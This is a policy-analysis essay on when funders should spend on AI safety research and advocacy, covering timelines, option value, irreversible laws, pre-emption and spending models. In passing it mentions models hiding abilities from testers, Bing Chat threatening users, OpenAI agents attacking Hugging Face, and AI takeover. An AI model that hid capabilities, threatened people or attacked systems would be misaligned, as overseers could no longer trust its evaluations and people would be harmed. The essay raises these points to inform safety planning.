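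Course setting is a reason to start early. If a field is training specialists for the wrong risk, finding out this year helps more than finding out in ten years. Self-improvement also favours an early start, because someone who gains a degree or political influence sooner has more years to use it. Growth, meaning work that produces more workers or money later, favours an early start too. Ord thought an hour of building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

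Ord's last reason is serial depth, which means that some jobs have stages that must follow one another, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He advised people to focus on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and to do most research on specific risks after that. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or that persuades academics and donors to take it seriously.

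This advice assumed that there was plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers it was 2050. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year, an hour of work added to it in 2014 would become about 115 hours by 2040, close to Ord's hundred, but only nine hours after twelve years and two and a half after five.

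### Preparing for an early critical period

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive is a reason to do some research now. Only people working today can help if it arrives soon, whereas many more will have had time to work on making it safe if it arrives late. Extra work usually achieves less as the total grows, so a year of research should do more good if AI arrives soon, when little other work will have been done.

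He compared work for two cases, AI arriving within 20 years (S) and AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L):

value of work for S ÷ value of work for L = (*p*_S/*p*_L) × (*n*_S/*n*_L) × (*r*_L/*r*_S)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness. *r* is the total work that each problem will have received by its deadline. It is inverted because Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so each extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*.

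He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Although the researchers thought late AI was more than four times as likely as early AI, their estimates implied that work aimed at early AI was still about three times as valuable.

That model assumes that today's work doesn't attract any more work. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that increasing the work done so far by one percent increases the work at every later date by one percent. The comparison then depends on past work instead of total work. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much past work, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and work for the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

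He had at most eight estimates of each quantity, and they varied widely. The lowest give a ratio of about 0.1 in the first model, and the highest about 150. The safest conclusion is that neither kind of work is clearly better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good project for one case can easily be better than an average project for the other.

The research grant is mostly useful if the critical period comes early, because its researchers would test their method on today's models. If the critical period comes in thirty years, the grant may matter more for the people it trains than for the method.

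### A median date of 2038

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. Its arrival is close to what a funder would mean by the start of the critical period. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. The definitions differ, but his median is close to the old survey's date of 2040, and the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12.

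He concludes that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates instead of choosing one. He thinks officials who wait for experts to agree will probably be left with only crude responses, because agreement is unlikely until transformative AI is almost here. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano that may erupt in one year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start on earthworks that would take years to build.

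Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and that there is about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within that time. A book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have had without this risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind Plan A, gives a median date of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks. On his dates, a book would keep less than half its value. A project that loses half its value is still a good choice if it would otherwise have had ten times the impact of the alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

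He also expects AI safety and governance to be less neglected later, which makes direct work more valuable now. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's argument, and it weakens Ord's own 2014 advice to leave most direct research until later.

Ord thinks that individuals don't each need to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each one. A small funder could therefore specialise, but it would first have to find out what other funders are paying for.

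### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

If Ord is right, waiting won't settle when the critical period will begin, but it may answer smaller questions, such as whether a particular bill would do more good than harm. In 1974, economists worked out how to value this kind of waiting, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

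Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until we know more. (Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value" because they use "option value" for something else.) The usual example is a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government can keep the forest this year and clear it next year, but it can't clear the forest this year and have it back the next. If biologists may soon discover that the forest is more valuable than expected, clearing it now gives up the chance to act on that discovery, and a comparison of today's average values doesn't include that loss.

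Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, list three conditions for this result: the benefits must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and it must be possible to learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delaying has no benefit if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

Suppose a funder is deciding whether to back a bill that is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of +10, or badly, with a value of −4. The bad outcome might be a weak law that overrides stricter state laws. Backing the bill now has an expected value of

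0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3

If the funder waits and learns which outcome to expect, it can back the bill in the good case and stay out in the bad one. If the policy window were certain to stay open, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 10, or 5. Acting now is worth 3, so the option value would be 2. But the window stays open only with probability *p*, so waiting is worth 5*p* and is better than acting now only if *p* is more than 0.6.

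The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Back the bill now | Wait | Wait if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5*p* | 0.60 |
| The bad outcome is −8 | 1 | 5*p* | 0.20 |
| The good outcome has an 80% chance | 7.2 | 8*p* | 0.90 |
| The new information is right 80% of the time | 3 | 3.6*p* | 0.83 |
| The critical period has a 10% chance of starting first | 3 | 4.5*p* | 0.67 |

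Waiting has value only if the information is reliable enough to change the decision. If the information were right only 70 percent of the time, the funder would still expect to gain slightly from backing the bill after bad news, so it would back the bill whatever it heard.

In practice, *p* depends on how long the wait is. Waiting two weeks for a lawyer's opinion early in a session may carry little risk, but waiting for the next session is much riskier. If the chance of another US window within two years is 42 percent, as the crude estimate suggests, waiting is worth 2.1. Over five years the chance rises to 74 percent, and waiting seems to be worth 3.7. But allowing for Ord's one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives by then lowers that value to about 3, no better than backing the bill now.

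A funder who has done this comparison shouldn't add a bonus for flexibility, because the 5*p* already includes it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that option value comes out of a properly done analysis and isn't a separate benefit. Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but affected the decision much less than more conventional questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. For the bill, it may be more useful to check whether +10 and −4 are reasonable.

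### Postponing research

Research usually has no fixed deadline like a vote, so the research grant usually has a higher *p*, which is the chance that a delayed result still arrives before the critical period, assuming that a prompt one would have. If Ord's one-in-five chance is spread evenly over the five years, the risk is a little over 4 percent a year, so a one-year wait has a *p* of about 0.96. If research had the same payoffs as the bill, waiting would be worth 4.8, far more than 3.

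Waiting can do more harm when a project has serial depth, meaning that some stages can't start until others finish. Suppose a project needs twelve researcher-years. If its parts are independent, three people could finish it in four years, or the funder could wait three years and then pay twelve people to finish it in one. Both plans end on the same date. But if the project has four year-long stages that each depend on the one before, hiring more people doesn't shorten the work. A three-year wait then moves the finish from year four to year seven, and the chance of missing the start of the critical period rises from about 16 to 27 percent.

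Even then *p* is about 0.87, so by this test the funder should wait. The test's weak point is its assumption that waiting will reveal whether the project is worth doing. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not the decision-maker acts from information that only acting can produce. Biologists can study a forest without clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill a well to learn whether there is any oil. The case for some action is stronger when only acting can produce the information.

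Alignment research is often more like drilling, because someone has to try a method to learn whether it can detect what models hide. If nobody else tries it, the funder will know no more in a year than it does today. Waiting is then worth only 3*p*, which is always less than 3.

The funder could instead pay for a pilot, a small version of the project. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right amount of early action depends on how much is needed to get the information. If a pilot costs 0.5 and reveals whether the full project is worth doing, the expected value is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the pilot is also the first stage of the project, the funder loses no time. A funder who expects AI to make later stages cheaper could start with the stages AI can't yet do.

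### What can a funder hold in reserve?

Money is the easiest thing to save, and Ord recommends building up resources that people can later use for whatever turns out to matter most. In 2014 he expected invested money to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A real return of 3 percent a year would do this in about 23 years.

But money still unspent when the critical period begins may come too late. At a 3 percent annual return, a dollar grows to $1.16 in five years. If there is a one-in-five chance that it is worthless by then, its expected value is about 93 cents. It may lose more value if other donors have already funded the best projects. It could also gain value if a warning creates excellent opportunities for late spending.

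Staff are harder to keep in reserve than money. A policy team still needs salaries between policy windows, and its members may leave or lose touch with legislators' aides. If a fifth of the original team leaves each year, only about half will remain after three years. It might be more practical to keep a small team that works on state bills and updates draft texts, and to set aside money to expand it when a window opens. Researchers lose less in a quiet period, because they can work on another problem and keep their skills.

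Ord lists political influence among the flexible resources, but an adviser's credibility may not last if she saves it for later. If she stays silent for five years, the officials who trusted her may have left and been replaced by people who don't know her. Using credibility can also increase it, for example when she warns officials about a problem that then appears.

A prediction that seems to fail can also destroy credibility. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development rapidly gets out of control. They meant it as an illustration, but many people took it as a firm forecast. Ord expects some of these readers to dismiss its warnings if 2027 passes without incident. Cotton-Barratt described a similar problem in 2015. If people prepare for something with a 1 percent chance of happening soon, their work will look foolish in most of the other 99 percent of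 cases, even if it was sensible. Advocates can reduce this risk by giving officials a range of dates and repeating it often.

### Should advocates wait for stronger evidence?

A failed campaign may make the next one harder, which is a reason to save credibility until the evidence is better. Suppose a strict safety law has a 10 percent chance of passing this year. If advocates wait, another opportunity has a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, and with stronger evidence they would then have a 40 percent chance of success. Waiting therefore gives the law a 24 percent chance overall.

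If they campaign now and fail, and the failure halves their later chance to 20 percent, the overall chance is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.208

or about 21 percent, so they should wait. If the failure reduces the later chance only to 30 percent, the total is about 26 percent, and they should campaign now. The quick passage of SB 53 after SB 1047 failed suggests that the smaller loss is possible.

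Many people have argued for waiting on the grounds that the evidence of serious risk is weak. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this argument and then criticises them. Several members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more moderate position, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments commit heavily to a policy. A strict rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger could burden companies for years without making anyone safer.

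Casper and colleagues reply that if governments demand evidence before they act, they may never get it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. A good safety record also doesn't rule out an unprecedented accident. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Tobacco companies and other industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

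Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures and count only one, a government AI institute, that the United States had fully adopted as of February 2025. California has since adopted several of them in SB 53.

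Fisher and Hanemann's point about drilling also applies to law. If only a reporting rule can reveal how often models misbehave inside companies, a legislature that waits for that evidence before acting learns very little. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that warming continues while governments postpone decisions on climate change. Similarly, a legislature that waits for proof of a catastrophic AI risk might not get it until the catastrophe happens.

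But some evidence arrives without a new law. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face when no federal AI law required it to, and outside researchers can test models that are already public. The two sides are also closer than the argument suggests, since Bommasani and his co-authors called for incident reporting and monitoring too, though without giving regulators a particular role. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

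Casper and colleagues are most convincing about rules that impose little burden and would produce information nobody can get otherwise. They say less about the political risk that even a weak law can close a policy window, as Kingdon observed.

In the AI Kill Switch Act, the reporting duty is process regulation and the government's power to order a shutdown is substantive. A team with limited credibility could press for the reporting duty now and wait to argue for the shutdown power until it has seen the reports. It should first ask legislators' aides whether their members would be willing to return to the subject. If they wouldn't, the team may do better to ask for both together.

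## How should a score treat decisions that are hard to reverse?

A law that lasts forty years instead of four does ten times as much good or harm. Public inattention helped old policies survive in Freitas-Groff's referendum data, and it would help a bad AI law survive too.

Suppose a rule has a probability *s* of helping by *b* a year, and otherwise does harm worth *c* a year. If it stays in force for *T* years, its expected value is

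(*s* × *b* − (1 − *s*) × *c*) × *T*

Suppose a rule would bring a benefit *b* of 10 a year if it helps and a harm *c* of 10 a year if it doesn't. If the probability *s* that it helps is 70 percent, its expected value is 4 a year, or 160 over forty years. If *s* is 40 percent, the expected loss is 2 a year, or 80 over forty years. The rule breaks even when *s* equals *c*/(*b* + *c*), so if the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, the funder needs to be 75 percent sure that the rule helps, however long it is likely to last.

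The formula assumes that good and bad rules last equally long. If legislators would repeal a bad rule after ten years, while a good one would last forty, the rule with the 40 percent chance is worth 0.4 × 10 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 × 10, or 100 instead of −80. A funder should therefore estimate the two lifetimes separately.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Rules, and the lack of them, can become hard to change in the same way.

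The Delaney Clause of 1958 stayed in force after the science behind it had changed. It barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Chemists later learned to detect traces far too small to matter, but the clause didn't let regulators ignore them. Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996 and left the rest in place. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had to withdraw its approval of a food dye, Red No. 3, because it caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said that the mechanism behind those cancers doesn't occur in humans.

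The absence of a rule can also last. In December 2000, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from federal commodity regulation and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to them. The market had grown roughly sevenfold by mid-2008. That September, such contracts nearly bankrupted the insurer AIG, but Congress did not regulate most of the market until 2010. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) explains why delay favours the industry. Firms become an interest group as they enter a new market and grow, so policymakers are in a race with them.

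Asbestos shows how hard it can be to reverse the use of a technology. Britain banned the last type in 1999, but many older schools and hospitals still contain it. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, still kills more than 2,000 people a year there, mostly because of exposure decades ago. How hard an AI model is to withdraw depends largely on how its developer releases it. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

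### A federal ban on state laws

The United States has spent more than a year arguing about whether to stop its states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. A law professor quoted in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) said this could invalidate parts of a Texas law passed with support from both parties.

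None of this had become a federal statute by late November, but it may already have affected state law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May with a version based on consumer notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

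For a funder, a federal override of state rules (pre-emption) replaces many small bets with one large one. If each state can write its own rule, a mistake in one affects fewer people, and the others can learn from it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as test beds where the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. Supporters of an override reply that companies can't easily follow dozens of different rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions.

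Supporters and opponents of a federal ban on state AI rules both have a reason to hurry. Once Congress passes a ban, lifting it takes another act of Congress. Every new state law makes a federal override harder, as a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom pointed out in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

The wording of the FRONTIER Act affects which mistakes states could correct. The version introduced in July would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, was rewriting it as a "floor", which would let stricter state laws stand. States could then correct a federal rule that turned out too weak, but not one that turned out too strict. A funder who thinks the rule is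 more likely to be too weak than too strict should therefore prefer the floor.

### Adopting slowly in order to learn

Two economic models give different answers to how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of these sectors can't switch back to the old one.

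Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let *μ* be the probability that one will come, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming at all. The chance of a disaster this year is then about *μ* × *λ*. Each year without one is mildly good news, and *μ* falls at a rate of *λμ*(1 − *μ*) a year. If *η* is the probability that a sector can't switch back, the sector should adopt the new technology once

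gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × lasting loss if the sector is stuck

In their example, *μ* starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

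A faster-growing technology should take longer to spread, because the riskiest sectors should wait longer to adopt it. They should wait because the damage grows with the technology's power. They also lose less by waiting when the technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, since most of its benefits are still to come. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. By the same formula, the safest sectors should adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18.

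Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down, but a single tax rate can't make sectors adopt it in the right order, because a very harmful use may also be very profitable. Disinformation, for example, may harm a democracy but make money for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

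### Adopting in order to learn at all

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. In his two-period model, adoption brings a benefit *b* per unit and, with probability *μ*, also does harm *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so without adoption nobody learns anything.

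Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt the technology in the first period, depending on how people learn. The last row assumes that laboratory tests would reveal half of all harmful technologies.

| Source of information | Can adoption be reversed? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
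|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | All | None |
| Real-world use | Yes | All | All |
| Real-world use | No | 69% | 45% |
| Laboratory tests | No | None | None |

(Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain slips, so these figures come from solving his equations directly.)

With a 27 percent chance of harm, adoption loses money on average in the first period. It is still worthwhile if people can reverse it, because they learn from it whether to continue. If they can't reverse it, they should adopt partially, enough to have a fair chance of detecting harm without being stuck with too much of it. If the information comes from laboratory tests, people learn nothing extra by adopting in the first period, and the risk of getting stuck is a reason to wait.

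The two papers therefore disagree mainly about where the information comes from, and less about how much irreversible damage matters. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and Gans accepts that irreversibility calls for caution. In his Project Syndicate commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

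The right assumption depends on the risk. Laboratory tests can't show how ten years of using chatbots will affect schoolchildren. Developers can test a model's hacking ability before release, though the Hugging Face breach shows that such a test can do harm outside the laboratory.

Gans's argument works best for harms that people can observe and survive, such as misinformation or job losses. He mostly leaves catastrophic risk aside. If the first clear sign of danger is that people have lost control of AI, they will have no later chance to act on what they learned. Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits this situation better, but it may still understate the case for caution because it assumes that wider use doesn't make a disaster more likely.

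### Rules that legislators can correct

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, was originally due to expire after about a year, but legislators extended it to July 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 federal draft under which the audit duties for frontier developers and the freeze on state laws would expire after three years.

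The cost is that good rules expire too. Suppose a rule would otherwise last fifteen years, and legislators would renew it after three with a probability of 60 percent if it is good and 30 percent if it is bad. With *b* and *c* at 10 again, the sunset clause changes the rule's value as follows:

| Chance that the rule helps | Value without a sunset | Value with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 18 |
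| 70% | 60 | 51.6 |

The sunset clause is worth having only if the chance that the rule helps is below about 64 percent, and even that assumes legislators can tell good rules from bad. Laws normally stay in force when legislators lose interest in them, and the clause removes that protection if legislators let rules lapse simply through inattention. The three-year limit also suits an AI law poorly if the critical period begins in year five.

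A scheduled review makes a rule less durable, but not as much as a sunset clause does, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The legislature has to pass any change and can ignore the department's advice. Reviews also give opponents a regular occasion to ask for exemptions.

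Lawmakers can also tie duties to what a model can do, so that the burden stays low if dangerous abilities never appear. Most AI laws use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for ability, because it is easier to measure. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations. According to CSIS, estimates from May 2026 show only three models above 10²⁶ and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

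The EU's AI Act comes closest to a real capability threshold, because the European AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, and the strictest duties then apply to it. An early version of SB 53 had a slower procedure, in which the attorney general would report the danger and wait for the legislature to pass a law. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, New York's legislators added a category to their RAISE Act for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. They later removed it, and CSIS notes that developers might have reached the same abilities with another technique.

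A capability threshold can keep a law relevant for longer, but its effect depends on the people who apply it. Officials who dislike the law can stop designating models without repealing it. The threshold also fails if a model can hide its abilities from testers.

### Can research lock in too?

Nobody can repeal a published method, so harmful research can be even harder to reverse than a harmful law. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They did this partly for safety, because people often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market, and the product's success intensified the race to build more powerful models.

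Christiano has argued that this research did more good than harm, partly because companies would soon have made their models useful in other ways. By the same reasoning, if a funder counts only a year of a method's benefits because others would have achieved the same result a year later, the funder should also count only a year of its harms. When the balance is unclear, researchers can share a method with a few developers before deciding whether to publish it, since publication can't be reversed.

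Research can also become stuck on one approach. Gans cites work by Kevin Bryan on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs more than safety or efficiency did, and the industry kept building on those designs. He thinks the same could happen in AI, because the market and the wish to beat established benchmarks push researchers towards a few architectures. If the leading one later proves dangerous, regulators may have no developed alternative to steer companies towards. He recommends funding work on designs few people are pursuing. Others are also less likely to do this work anyway, though many of these designs are neglected because they don't work well.

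Standards can make this worse. Suppose the research grant produces a good test for hidden behaviour, and legislators write that test into law. Developers would then have a reason to train models to pass it, and nobody would have to use a better test until the law was amended. It would be safer to let developers use any test that finds a required share of the secrets planted in models the test's designers have never seen.

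### Choices that can't wait for better advice

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), argues that people can't always leave hard-to-reverse decisions to future AI systems. They expect AI to help with forecasts, policy design and even long-term strategy, which could be a reason to delay the hardest decisions until AI gives better advice than people can. But they also expect rapid AI-driven progress to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

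Preventing an AI takeover is the clearest case, since people can't rely on an AI system's advice about whether to trust it. Another case is the ownership of resources in space. Russia grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and modern Russia still has much of that land. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that the first country or company to reach the resources of the solar system could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance in the same way. They want international agreements well before that happens.

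An agreement made now can leave open who gets what. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, bars countries from claiming territory in space, though governments disagree about whether companies may own what they mine there. This kind of rule is easier to justify under uncertainty than a permanent allocation, because people can replace it when they know more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that early laws on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own, could affect the welfare of such minds for a very long time. It is unclear even whether a given policy would help or harm. Giving AI systems rights could make a takeover easier, but it could also give them less reason to attempt one. Some mistakes would be much harder to correct than others. A legislature that withheld votes from digital minds could grant them later. If it granted one vote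 to each copy of a system, the copies could soon outnumber human voters and block any attempt to take the votes back. With protection from suffering, withholding is the harder mistake to correct, because a legislature can lift an unnecessary protection but can't undo suffering that has already happened.

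## How can timing, decay and replacement be put into one score?

To compare the two grants, a funder has to combine its rough estimates of how long a law would last, how soon someone else would find the same method, and when the critical period might begin. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines similar estimates in a model of how fast to spend money on AI risk. In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for the problem and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks, turns out well.

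### Research and influence that wear out

The funder in the model splits its spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the degree of control that people worried about AI risk have over how AGI develops, and it can come from personal connections or from laws. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, money *M* (in millions of dollars), research *R* and influence *I* change at these yearly rates:

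- d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*_R − *x*_I
- d*R*/d*t* = *x*_R^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- d*I*/d*t* = *x*_I^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c* − 0.25*I*

Money grows at a rate *r* and shrinks by whatever the funder spends on research (*x*_R) and influence (*x*_I). Research spending is raised to the power of 0.3 and influence spending to the power of 0.2, so both have diminishing returns. Doubling the yearly research budget produces only 23 percent more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15 percent more new influence.

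The term *I*^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for a funder who already has some. The factor *c* makes influence harder to gain over time, because other groups also want to influence AI companies. It falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as it did in 2015.

The last terms in the second and third equations are the decay rates. Influence decays at 25 percent a year, a half-life of 2.8 years, and research at 3 percent a year, a half-life of about 23 years. Influence can decay because, for example, the company that listens to an adviser falls behind its rivals.

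Research and influence then combine into one number, preparedness:

*S* = (0.6*R*^0.3 + 0.4*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Preparedness is 100 with 100 units each of research and influence, 36 with 200 units of research and no influence, and 9 with 200 units of influence and no research. In this model, research does little good if nobody can get developers to use it.

Preparedness determines the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment:

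*Q* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* is the curve's steepness. In Cook and Corlouer's medium-difficulty case, the chance of success in 2022 is 10 percent and *l* is 0.1. The first 11 units of extra preparedness raise the chance to 25 percent, and the next 11 raise it to 50 percent, so early work can make later work more valuable. The funder averages *Q* over the possible arrival dates of AGI, weighted by their probability, and discounts by 2 percent a year for other disasters that would make the work pointless.

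(The version on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk contains some misprints. It leaves out the division in *Q*, which would make every probability greater than 1, and gives the decay rate for research as "−0-03". It also subtracts a negative decay rate for influence, which would make influence grow. The forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has the first two right.)

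To support the 3 percent decay rate for research, Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1 and 30 percent of current research on language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Both versions give 0.12 as the decay rate at both ends of this range, but by their formula the slow end should be about 0.03. The formula also spreads the loss over 38 years, although 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, the range is roughly 4 to 16 percent a year, so 3 percent is slower decay than even their most optimistic guess implies. Research on subjects other than language models may last longer, which would help justify the figure.

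### How much to spend, and on what

In most of their cases, Cook and Corlouer find that the funder should spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital each year in the 2020s. They estimate that actual spending in 2022 was at most 3 percent. The best schedule divides the money roughly evenly between research and influence.

But the even split results from the guesses. When Cook and Corlouer assumed that research and influence could fully replace each other, the best schedule put nearly all the money into research, because research was cheaper. The split is therefore weak evidence that a funder should treat the bill grant and the research grant equally.

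Another version of the model gave the funder a warning that AGI would arrive on a known date. With a six-month warning, during which the funder could spend a tenth of its remaining money, the discounted chance of success rose by 36 percent. With a one-year warning and a fifth of the money, it rose by 56 percent. These are relative gains, so a 20 percent chance would become about 27 or 31 percent. They are a reason for a funder to plan for a warning and keep some money to use when it comes. But in the model, the prospect of a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand.

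The size of these gains depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. Cook and Corlouer raise research spending to the power of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. If they counted money in dollars instead of millions of dollars, early spending would produce 63 times as much new research, but late spending would produce only about twice as much, before allowing for the research that already exists. Late spending would then look much less valuable relative to early spending, even though nothing real had changed.

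### Guesses and a missing rival

The model has about 40 free parameters. Cook writes that he thought about each estimate for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His 90 percent range for the decay of influence is 15 to 300 percent a year, or a half-life of 12 weeks to nearly five years. His range for research is 1 to 20 percent a year, or a half-life of three and a half to 69 years. The two ranges overlap, so research might decay faster than influence.

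Cook and Corlouer's estimate of potentially available wealth was out of date within weeks, because more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. When Cook later drew nearly all the parameters at random, the best constant rate of spending was 4 to 6 percent a year. This is still more than funders were spending, but far below 35 percent.

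The answer also depends on whether money left over after AGI arrives has value in the model. It does in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which adds a reason to save, but not in Cook and Corlouer's model.

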